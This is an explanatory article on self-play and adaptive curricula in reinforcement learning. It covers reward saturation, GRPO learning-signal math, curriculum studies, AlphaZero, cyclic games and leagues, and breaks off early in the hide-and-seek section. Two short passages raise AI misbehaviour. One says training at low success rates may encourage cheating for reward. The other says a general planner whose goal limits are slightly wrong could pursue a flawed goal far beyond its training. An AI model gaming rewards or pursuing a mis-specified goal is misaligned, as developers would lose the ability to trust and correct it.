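# Self-play and adaptive curricula as sources of unending optimization pressure

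## Why a fixed set of tasks stops teaching an agent

Self-play and adaptive curricula train artificial agents on tasks that get harder as the agent gets better. In self-play, the agent's opponent, or whatever sets its tasks, is a copy or an earlier version of the agent. An adaptive curriculum is the broader category, which includes any supply of training tasks that changes in response to the agent's current performance. Researchers use these methods because once an agent succeeds at a task every time, more practice on it hardly changes the agent.

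Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system is called the *agent*, and it acts in an *environment*, such as a game, a simulated landscape, or a computer with files on it. At each step the agent chooses an action using its *policy*, a rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. In most current systems the policy is a neural network. A *reward* is a number that scores the result. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim as a policy with the highest possible expected sum of rewards. One run through a task is an *attempt*, also called an "episode" or "rollout" in the research literature. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm makes an *update*, adjusting the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

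Language models learn this way too. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain give the example of a model prompted to fix a bug in a code repository. The model edits the code, and an automated grader runs the test suite and scores the attempt.

A training update depends on differences between attempts. A common method for training language models is to have the model try the same problem several times and score each attempt against the group's average. If five of eight attempts succeed, the update makes those five more likely and the other three less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt matches the average, so the scores give the update no direction.

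The *learning signal* is the information in a batch of attempts about which behaviour to reinforce. It vanishes when all the attempts score the same. *Reward saturation* occurs when an agent earns nearly the maximum reward on its tasks, so that training hardly changes it. *Optimization pressure* is the extent to which training keeps changing an agent towards higher reward.

### A Go board with one player

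A one-player board game shows how learning saturates on a fixed task. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a player who places black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, which takes 72 stones and encloses the other 289 points. A learner can find this solution by trial and error. After that, more games or a better learning algorithm would not make it more capable, because there is nothing left to learn from the game.

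If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have kept playing for millennia. The board and the aim are the same, but white's stones and the territory they enclose get in black's way, and black's best move now depends on what white has done and is likely to do.

In a board game, the difficulty comes from the other player. If that player is also learning, the difficulty changes without anyone having to design a harder board. Each time white finds a better reply, black's old strategy works less well and black has something new to learn. Leibo and colleagues call this kind of adaptive curriculum, which arises from the interaction of learning agents, an *autocurriculum*. Self-play, the method behind the Go and chess program AlphaZero, is the best-known way to get one.

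Saturation is less clear-cut in language models than on the one-player board. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning (2026)* calls a problem saturated when the current model's chance of solving it is close to 1, so the model may still fail occasionally. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can still learn from such problems by training it only on the roughly 4,300 mathematics problems that the model had solved in eight attempts out of eight. Ordinary training raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.15 to 28.93 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 35.76 to 38.74 for one with 4 billion. The second gain is not negligible. It may be partly because a model that solves a problem 95% of the time passes that filter about two times in three, and will still fail occasionally during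 training.

They then had the model write wrong solutions on purpose and put two of them into each group of eight. The averages rose to 31.53 and 41.22. So a mastered problem can still help, at least when the grader checks only the final answer and the model's reasoning can still improve. But the gain came from failures that had to be added deliberately, because the model now rarely failed these problems on its own.

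### The problem problem

If tasks stop teaching an agent, someone has to keep making new ones. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem", the engineering problem of producing large numbers of interesting environments for agents to learn in. They were thinking of the simulated mazes and foraging grounds used in academic research, and compared the work of building them to video game design.

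Building training tasks has since become an industry. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell training environments to them. Most said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000, though an unusually complex software engineering task could cost $20,000. A replica website for agents to practise on costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned figures near $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Barber and Denain also cite a press report that, as of September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

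These tasks are expensive to build and soon stop being useful. A task that the model always passes or always fails teaches it nothing, and the interviewees wanted a starting pass rate of at least 2 or 3%. Once the rate reaches about 70%, a laboratory might discard the task and move on to harder ones. According to *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that work through a computer's command line, when developers discard environments that no longer separate better attempts from worse ones, they lose the money spent on building them and are left with a less diverse set of tasks.

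Leibo and colleagues looked to biology for a way to keep generating new problems. They argue that life on Earth never ran out of problems because each species is part of the others' environment. Early photosynthesizing organisms, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which later organisms had to tolerate or could use. They do not claim that interacting agents in a computer are certain to do the same, because agents can also cycle through the same strategies, as players of rock-paper-scissors do, and relearn ones they had dropped.

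*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) stresses another limit, which is that self-play changes the opponent but not the game. Self-play lets an agent learn more from Go, but no amount of it at Go or the video game Dota will produce an agent that can drive a car or write poetry, since neither game requires those skills. Clune proposes letting algorithms generate the environments as well as the opponents.

### Three training regimes

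It is tempting to set self-play against "fixed tasks" and leave it there. That lumps together two situations that behave quite differently.

A *fixed task suite* is a finite set of training tasks that does not change as the agent improves. A *fixed broad distribution* is a very large or endless supply of varied tasks, drawn in the same way throughout training. The usual example, which *Reinforcement Learning* also gives, is a video game that generates a new random level for every attempt, so that the agent has to cope with levels in general instead of fitting itself to one. An *adaptive curriculum* may use the same level generator, but the agent's results so far influence which levels come next.

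Suppose an agent learns to plan through long self-play, while another trained on a dozen fixed levels does not. The first agent may have learned to plan because its tasks kept pace with it, or simply because it saw many more situations. In the second case, a broad fixed distribution of tasks would have worked as well.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, ran one of the cleaner comparisons of fixed and adaptive difficulty. They wrote programs that generate problems for language models at an adjustable level of difficulty. In the sorting program, for instance, a higher level means a longer list of numbers. One copy of a model practised sorting at levels 0 to 1, another at levels 0 to 20, and a third at levels 0 to 100. A fourth had an adaptive range, which began at the easiest level, added a harder one whenever the model got 90% right at the current top level, and dropped the easiest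 levels as it moved up. The key measure was the share of problems on which the model's attempts did not all get the same score, since only those problems provide a learning signal.

At levels 0 to 1, that share fell to zero and learning stalled. The program could have kept producing new short lists forever, so an endless supply of problems does not prevent saturation if they are all easy. With a high enough top level, the share stayed above zero, so a broad distribution need not saturate within any realistic budget. But the share was well below what the adaptive range achieved, because the model spent most of its attempts on problems that were too easy or too hard for it.

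A careful engineer may be able to pick a better fixed range for a single program. But Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 such programs at once. After 400 steps, the top levels that the adaptive ranges had reached varied from 0 to 12 depending on the program, and nobody could have known them in advance. Fixed ranges of 0 to 20 covered all of those levels and still gave consistently worse results than the adaptive ranges.

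A model with 1.5 billion parameters had already saturated on a fixed suite of about 136,000 problems after more than 20,000 hours of processor time. Further training on the same suite raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. Switching to 400 adaptive programs raised it by 3.37 points, with less than a third of the extra computing. But the new tasks were also of different kinds, so the larger gain can't be credited to adaptation alone. The kinds of task matter a good deal by themselves. In a separate test where all the training was adaptive, models did better on 50 unfamiliar programs as the number they had practised on rose from 1 to 4 to 16 to 256. The comparison on 256 programs isolates the effect of adaptation, and adaptive training did have an advantage there. All of these results are scores, which don't show how the models arrived at their answers.

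### Heuristics and planning

An agent can arrive at a good action in at least two ways. It can follow a *heuristic*, a learned rule that maps situations to actions without comparing possible futures. Or it can use *planning*, which means representing possible future courses of action and evaluating them to choose what to do. Planning requires a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

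Two hypothetical agents view a maze from above and have to walk to the exit. The first follows a heuristic of taking, at every junction, the corridor that points most nearly towards the exit. The second has a world model, in effect a map that predicts where each step leads, and it traces several routes on the map before it moves. If the corridors that point at the exit lead there in every training maze, the two agents make the same turns and collect the same reward, so nobody could tell them apart by watching.

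In a new maze, the corridor pointing straight at the exit is a dead end, and the open route starts by leading away from the exit. The planner sees on its map that the corridor is closed and takes the open route. The other agent walks into the dead end, returns to the junction, and follows the same rule into the dead end again.

An agent that already earns full reward on its training tasks, such as a fixed set of mazes, may have learned a map or a crude rule of thumb. Both earn the same reward on those tasks, so more of the same training will not replace one with the other.

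Solving an unfamiliar maze does not show that an agent is planning, because a general heuristic can also succeed there. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will find the way out of any maze whose walls all connect, without a map or any thought about the route ahead. Distinguishing such a heuristic from planning requires either a test on which that heuristic fails or an examination of the network's internals.

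Psychologists faced the same difficulty with rats. In Edward Tolman's detour experiment, described in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017), rats learned three paths of different lengths to food. The experimenters then blocked the shortest path. The rats quickly found the next-best path with few errors, which the paper takes as evidence of goal-directed behaviour. A habit of running the old path would have had to wear off first.

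Long practice can also make behaviour less flexible. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Adams let some rats earn food by pressing a lever 100 times and others 500 times, then made the food repellent by pairing it with a nausea-inducing drug. The rats trained for 100 presses then pressed far less, while those trained for 500 pressed about as much as before, apparently out of habit. The parallel with machines is loose, because an agent without a learning signal hardly changes, while the rats evidently kept changing long after they had mastered the lever.

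It is unclear whether training that never saturates favours general planning more than fixed tasks do. As mazes keep getting harder, every simple rule might eventually stop working, leaving planning as the only method that succeeds. Or the agent might just learn many more rules.

The answer matters to people who want agents with limited goals, such as doing one bounded job and then stopping. A general planner can pursue its goal in situations nobody foresaw, so if training got the limits of that goal slightly wrong, the agent could competently pursue the flawed goal far from its training tasks. Training that never saturates also keeps changing the agent, so a limit that held at one stage may not hold at the next.

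## How the learning signal depends on the success rate

How much an agent can learn from a task depends largely on its *success rate*, the probability p that it currently solves the task in one attempt. If the task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, as when a grader checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the average reward is p. A successful attempt scores 1 − p above that average, and a failed one scores p below it.

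The *variance* of the reward is the average squared distance from its average. Successes happen with probability p and contribute p(1 − p)². Failures happen with probability 1 − p and contribute (1 − p)p². The variance is their sum, p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p], which simplifies to p(1 − p) because the bracket equals 1.

The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p), which equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². The squared term is never negative, so the variance peaks at 0.25 when that term is zero, at p = 0.5. The variance is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The curve is symmetrical, so by this measure a task the agent solves 1% of the time is worth the same as one it solves 99% of the time.

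### Scoring attempts against their group

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a common version of the training method that scores each attempt against its group's average. Some earlier methods needed a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (the square root of their variance). The advantage's sign and size set the direction and strength of the update.

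With five successes in eight attempts, the group average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of 0.77 and each failure has −1.29. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. In both cases the advantages add up to zero, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that they always do. GRPO therefore learns only from differences within a group, and a group whose attempts all get the same result provides no learning signal.

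If the attempts are independent, the chance of a wasted group of G attempts is p^G + (1 − p)^G. The first term is the chance that all succeed, and the second is the chance that all fail. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a model needs an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce at least one success and one failure.

| Success rate | Variance | Wasted groups of 8 | Wasted groups of 64 | Average attempts to see both outcomes |
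|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 85% | 27% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | almost none | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% | 53% | 100 |

Larger groups make very hard and very easy tasks more usable. A model with a 2% success rate has only a 15% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts. In 64 attempts the chance is about 73%, but generating them takes eight times as much compute. At a 99% success rate, more than half of groups of 64 are still wasted because every attempt succeeds.

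In a run analysed in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups gave no update at the worst point, which left the model effectively frozen. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of problems a model solved in every attempt kept rising during training, so fewer problems in each batch contributed to learning. Its remedy, *dynamic sampling*, discards groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and keeps drawing problems until the batch contains only mixed groups.

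Dynamic sampling keeps every update informative, but the discarded attempts still use computing time. Researchers who use the method can easily overlook this time because they usually count only the steps in which the model learned. The share of discarded attempts grows as the model masters more problems. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the share levels off before it reaches 100%, because the model still solves some problems only part of the time. A large fixed task suite can therefore lose most of its learning signal but keep some.

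Plain GRPO can't learn from groups whose rewards are all equal, but some variants can. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one, RL-ZVP, that uses the model's uncertainty about each word or word fragment it wrote to create advantages for these groups. This supplies a contrast that the rewards lack, as did the deliberately wrong solutions that Yang and colleagues added to their groups.

### Signal and noise

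Plain GRPO can learn only from mixed groups, but a mixed group does not guarantee learning. If a grader ignores the answers and marks each one right or wrong with equal probability, the success rate stays at 0.5 and the variance is at its maximum, but there is nothing to learn. Each update pushes the model in some direction, and over many updates the pushes cancel out.

*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) derives a formula that shows why. The size of the average GRPO update on a problem is the product of two factors. One is the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1 − p)). The other is the size of the difference between the average change that would make successful attempts more likely and the average change that would make failed attempts more likely. With the coin-tossing grader, successes and failures are the same kind of attempt, so the second factor is zero.

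The first factor peaks at p = 0.5, but the second depends on the problem and the model, so the largest update need not fall exactly there. The standard deviation also falls off more gently than the variance. At p = 0.9 the standard deviation is 0.3, or 60% of its peak, while the variance is down to 36% of its peak. Assuming that no single word can change the update by more than a fixed amount, Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that the update shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. They present the analysis as a simplified intuition, not a full theory of training.

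In practice the training algorithm estimates the average update from a handful of attempts, and the estimate varies from one handful to the next. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the squared size of the average update divided by the variance of these estimates. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) proved in *SPEED-RL* that, for a group of N attempts with success rate p, this ratio is less than 4N × p(1 − p) when N is at least 3 and p is below 1/4 or above 3/4.

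The experiments used 24 attempts per problem, so the ratio is at most about 8.6 at p = 0.9 and 0.95 at p = 0.99. Once the ratio drops below 1, a standard guarantee that an update improves the model on average no longer holds.

The theorem shows that noise overwhelms the learning signal when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. It doesn't show that the signal is strongest at 50%, because it doesn't cover the middle range and gives only an upper limit elsewhere. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) derives an upper limit on learning efficiency that peaks at 50%, but actual efficiency could fall below that limit and peak at a different success rate. Together, these results make a solid case for intermediate difficulty but a weaker one for a success rate of exactly 50%.

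Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a training method. The model first makes four to eight attempts at a problem, and it continues to 24 attempts only if the first ones include both a success and a failure. This screening can save a lot of work. In a sample of 1,000 problems from a common training set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all 50 attempts at about 34% of the problems. With screening, models reached target scores on mathematics tests 3.3 times faster on average, with speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 6.1 times.

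The preprint carries a notice, dated 5 September 2025, that it contains an unspecified issue under investigation and that its results may change. Readers can check the theorem themselves, since it rests on a few lines of algebra about coin tosses, but the speed-ups are much harder for outsiders to confirm.

### Averages that hide the extremes

Even brief screening uses up attempts. Predicting a problem's difficulty from its text, before the model tries it, takes less compute. Prompt Curriculum Learning, for example, trains a small network to predict the success rate and then picks problems whose predicted rate is near 0.5.

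Mahrooghi and colleagues point out a flaw in this approach. Suppose the small network can't distinguish a set of problems that the model always solves from an equally large set that it never solves. The best single prediction for all of them is 0.5, so they look ideal, but every group the model generates on them gives no learning signal. In general, a predicted rate of m suggests a variance of m(1 − m), but the true average variance is lower by the variance of the real success rates among problems that look alike to the predictor. In the example, both quantities are 0.25, so the true average variance is zero.

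An alternative, Goldilocks, trains the small network to predict the spread of rewards within a group. In a comparison of the methods, each used the same number of processors and a pool of more than 3 million mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Prompt Curriculum Learning kept the average reward closer to 0.5, but Goldilocks produced substantially fewer wasted groups. Final accuracy was 52.6% with Goldilocks, 50.6% with Prompt Curriculum Learning and 48.3% with ordinary GRPO. On four other models, Goldilocks did better than ordinary GRPO and Prompt Curriculum Learning did worse.

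The advantage was less consistent on a pool of about 50,000 problems, where the same problems came up more often. A method that simply tracked past results on each problem beat Goldilocks by about three percentage points on this pool for one of the five models.

Training accuracy in SPEED-RL stayed much closer to 0.5 than in ordinary training. That average alone doesn't show that the individual problems were of middling difficulty, since a mix of problems the model always solved and problems it never solved could also produce it. SPEED-RL ruled out such a mix by selecting only problems that had already produced at least one success and one failure.

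### When a curriculum helps

Selecting tasks by difficulty helps most when the learner would otherwise get hardly any useful feedback. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. An agent chooses a number and is rewarded according to how close it is to a target. The agent also receives a penalty for effort, which grows as the number moves away from zero. In the *dense* version, the reward changes smoothly with distance from the target, so even a distant guess gives the agent a direction in which to improve. In the *sparse* version, the reward for matching the target is close to zero unless the number is near the target.

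With dense rewards, an agent that started a hundred times farther from the target took only slightly longer to learn, and curricula made little difference. With sparse rewards, the learning time could grow exponentially with the starting distance. The penalty for effort made learning even harder, because an agent that started near zero could settle there, saving effort and never finding the target. Vastola and colleagues call this "quitting".

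The curricula that worked began with wide exploration, so the agent hit the target often enough to learn from it and did not settle into quitting. Exploration narrowed once the agent had moved far enough towards the target. If exploration narrowed too early, the agent fell back into quitting. Agents also learned faster when the effective size of the target shrank as they got closer to it.

This model is much simpler than a language model or a robot. The agent takes one action per attempt and has little to learn about representing its surroundings. Many real agents also predict future reward, which should help them learn when rewards are sparse, but this one does not. Still, the model offers a reason why curricula disappoint in some experiments and are essential in others.

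Evidence from language models is mixed in a way that fits this explanation. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested several easy-to-hard schedules on deductive reasoning problems and found no consistent gain over drawing the problems at random. The random draws may already have included enough problems the models could solve. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tracked training problems that the models initially could not solve. Over successive rounds of a curriculum, the models began to solve more of these problems often enough for rewards to give a learning signal.

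According to *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), training in stages helps only if the combined difficulty of the stages is roughly no greater than the difficulty of attempting the final task directly. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and an untrained model gets each one right once in 100 tries. It will get all three right about once in a million attempts. If the model can master each step before attempting the next, it needs about 100 attempts to find each step, or 300 in all, plus the practice to make each step reliable. This advantage disappears if the intermediate tasks are very hard or too numerous.

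### What laboratories look for

AI laboratories accept tasks with success rates far below 50%. Barber and Denain report a minimum success rate of 2 or 3% or, alternatively, a requirement of at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With a success rate of 2%, a group of 128 attempts has a 92% chance of containing a success. When just one of 64 attempts succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 7.9, against −0.13 for each failure. A single lucky attempt can therefore strongly influence the update, which is one reason to worry that training at low success rates encourages cheating.

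One founder was wary of tasks with a success rate of zero unless a person had solved them without seeing the answer, because they might be impossible. Another interviewee thought some tasks at zero were worth including alongside others at 5% and 30%, because the hardest ones become learnable as the model improves. Another measure of useful difficulty is *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward on a task and the agent's reward, which is zero on an impossible task.

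The variance formula gives little reason to retire tasks at around 70%, as the same person suggested. At p = 0.7 the variance is 0.21, which is 84% of its maximum, and only about 6% of groups of eight are wasted. Cost may be a better explanation. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of about $2,400 in computing per task during training. A laboratory paying that much may prefer tasks on which the model has more room to improve. A model that succeeds 70% of the time can gain at most 30 percentage points, while one that succeeds 30% of the time can gain 70, although the variance is the same.

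Published methods also favor harder problems. *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes problems once the success rate exceeds 80%, and at each step trains only on problems where at least half the attempts fail. That rule worked better than only removing groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail.

However, retiring easy tasks can also harm a model. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes models trained only on hard problems. Given many attempts at each problem, they could solve a growing number that the original model could not. But with prolonged training, their single-attempt accuracy fell because they forgot how to solve easier problems. A laboratory may therefore need to bring back some retired tasks.

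A problem's difficulty also depends on the model and how long its responses can be, so a developer can't measure it just once. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that when a model was allowed to write responses four times as long to the same problems, the share that counted as hard for it fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Moving a set of 15,470 problems from one model to another changed whether almost a third of them were never, sometimes or always solved.

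### Steady rewards and continuing change

Training is *unsaturating* if the agent keeps getting tasks on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If a curriculum always holds the success rate at 0.5, the average reward is 0.5 both on the first day and a year later, even if the later tasks would have been far too hard for the early agent. The reward curve can therefore stay flat while the agent improves a great deal, so measuring progress requires a separate test of fixed difficulty.

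The pressure to improve can continue indefinitely even if the reward for each task never exceeds 1, however many tasks the agent has already mastered. Training that never saturates therefore does not by itself give the agent a goal of accumulating as much of anything as possible.

Careful selection alone cannot keep the signal going forever. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their screening method, the best possible model is still one that solves every problem every time. If a model reached that point on a fixed task suite, no mixed groups would be left to select.

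Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, traced this process within a single task, in which a small network learned to cross a 7-by-7 grid. They calculated which squares were informative, meaning that the agent could reach them and the outcome from them was uncertain. Early in training, these squares lay near the goal. As the agent mastered the last part of the route, they moved back towards the start, where only a small, hard region remained at the end. The useful difficulty shifted as the agent improved, as in an adaptive curriculum, but the task had a limited amount of it.

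A persistent signal also does not determine what the agent learns. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) argue that measures of current progress miss much of a task's value, which comes partly from preparing the agent for other tasks. They had a language model estimate those later benefits for 256 goals in Craftax, a survival and crafting game, and combined the estimates with measurements of the agent's progress. Across the full set of goals, the improvement ranged from slightly faster learning to larger gains that lasted until the end of training, depending on how the agent carried skills from one goal to another.

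The success rate is just as uninformative about whether the agent is learning more heuristics or learning to plan.

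## Self-play: an opponent that improves with the agent

In a competitive game, self-play can keep an agent's success rate near one half without anyone having to measure how hard a task is, because the opponent is a copy of the agent and improves whenever the agent does. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, a descendant of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020).

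### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate neural network for each game. Given a board position, the network produces probabilities p for all possible moves, as a first guess at what to play. It also produces v, an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random settings, so its guesses are useless at first.

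Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation follows one path through the tree of possible moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. At each step, the simulation favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good evaluations so far, and moves it has rarely tried. Most simulations go through the promising moves. The share that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the first guess p because it draws on hundreds of evaluations of later positions.

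The program then picks a move at random in proportion to π. It does this for both sides, with some added noise so that it tries unusual moves, until the game ends with a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the *loss*:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures how badly the network predicted the result. If it estimated 0.2 for a player who won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The sum runs over all moves a and compares the network's first guess with the search's choice. Suppose the network rated the only two moves equally, and the search put 80% of its simulations on one of them. The sum is then 0.69, and it falls to its minimum of 0.50 once the network also gives that move 80%. In the last term, θ stands for the network's parameters and c is a constant. This term penalises large parameters, which discourages the network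 from fitting the quirks of particular games.

So the network learns to predict immediately what had taken 800 simulations to work out, and the next search starts from better predictions. AlphaZero always uses the latest network to play the next games, whereas its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, promoted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the best one so far. AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate 44 million games. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours.

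AlphaZero's tree search plans using the rules of the game as an exact world model. But its designers wrote the search themselves, so AlphaZero's success doesn't show that competition produces planning. Whether the trained network also looks ahead internally is a separate question.

### Why the expected result stays even

A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is the other's loss, and *symmetric* if both players have the same options and payoffs. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) uses φ(v, w) for the result that agent v can expect against agent w, with zero meaning a tie. In a symmetric zero-sum game, φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). When an agent plays a copy of itself, this becomes φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v). Only zero equals its own negative, so the expected result is a tie.

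The two sides also stay evenly matched as they learn. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) studies players who start with the same strategy and update it with the same algorithm, so their strategies remain identical at every step. Chess is not quite symmetric, because White moves first. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) restores the symmetry by treating two games, one with each colour, as a single contest.

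None of this depends on skill. Two copies of a beginner break even, and so do two copies of a champion.

Developers therefore measure progress against other opponents, such as the agent's older versions. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, turns the results into ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If each round of training adds 100 points, each new version has an expected score of 64% against the previous one. After ten rounds, the agent is rated 1,000 points above its first version and has an expected score of 99.7% against it.

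The table compares three possible opponents for the agent after those ten rounds, assuming no draws.

| Opponent | Expected score | Variance of the result | Chance that eight games all end the same way | Expected score after another 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current copy | 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 64% |
| Previous version | 64% | 0.23 | 2.8% | 76% |
| First version | 99.7% | 0.003 | 97.5% | 99.8% |

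Another 100 points would raise the agent's score against its current copy by 14 percentage points. Against the first version, it would add only about a seventh of a percentage point, so an agent that trained only against that version would have almost nothing to learn from. Balduzzi and colleagues use calculus to make the same point, that the slope an agent follows to improve is close to zero once it is far stronger than a fixed opponent. A beginner also learns little from a fixed opponent that is far too strong, because it loses every game.

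### Games without a best player

Ten successive gains of 100 rating points add up to 1,000 only if a single number can describe strength. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game *transitive* if every agent v has a rating f(v) and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). Elo converts this difference into an expected score, but still ranks all players on a single scale. In a transitive game, if each version of an agent beats the one before it, the latest version beats all the earlier ones.

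In a *cyclic* game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each agent's wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others, so its results average to zero over all possible opponents. If an agent that always plays rock trains repeatedly against a copy of its latest version, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so a rating based only on those matches would keep rising, even though the fourth version is identical to the first. The learning signal never vanishes, but the unending optimization pressure produces no overall improvement.

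Cycles also occur in less trivial games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their coins among several areas. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. With ten coins each and three areas, the division (0, 6, 4) beats (6, 4, 0) by taking the last two areas. It loses to (4, 0, 6), which loses to (6, 4, 0).

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play is reliable only to the extent that the transitive part dominates.

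Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of playing styles that beat one another in cycles at that skill level. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at the tip, where the strongest players have few distinct styles.

The middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each strategy signals an identifying number by where it places its stones on its own half of the board. It reads the opponent's number from the opponent's stones, looks up which of them is supposed to win, and resigns if it is the loser. Nobody would play like this, but the construction proves that the rules of Go allow enormous cycles. On this account, self-play works in Go because a program with a good search starts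 high on the spinning top, where the cycles are smaller.

### Leagues of past and specialist opponents

The simplest remedy for cycling is to keep the agent's old versions and train against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that has played rock and then paper would next face an equal mix of the two. Its best reply is paper again, which beats rock and ties with paper, while scissors would beat paper but lose to rock. With this method, called *fictitious play*, the collection of past strategies approaches an equal mix of all three moves. If both players use that mix, neither can do better by switching to another strategy, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*. No opponent can expect to beat it.

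A *league* extends self-play to a population of agents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included past versions of its agents and *exploiters*, agents that look for weaknesses in the others. If a main agent switches to a new style and forgets how to handle an old one, it soon meets an opponent that exploits that weakness.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested how large a population has to be. For each of several real games, they collected about 1,000 playing programs of varying strength and recorded how they did against one another. They then simulated a learner that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of its population with the weakest program that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which depended on the game, almost all runs reached the strongest programs. A single agent was enough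 in a purely transitive game, while no population was large enough in a purely cyclic one. Developers can't calculate the right size for a large game in advance because that would require searching the entire game.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents in Blotto and a related game, giving each method the same amount of training. The best method trained each useful agent only against opponents it already beat or tied with. This kept the population varied by letting agents build on their strengths. If an agent that plays rock trains against paper instead, it shifts towards scissors, and the population loses a distinct style.

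Ordinary self-play did worst when Balduzzi and colleagues evaluated only its final agent. When they evaluated all the agents it had produced, it still did worst in the related game but slightly beat two of the three population methods in Blotto. So some of a league's advantage may come simply from keeping old agents.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) went beyond board games, where the moves are fixed from the start, to test whether competition could also teach agents to use objects. They placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly generated walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

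The hiders each received a reward of +1 at every moment when all of them were out of sight, and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp, and the only other rule was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

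Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | Approximate games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Start of training |
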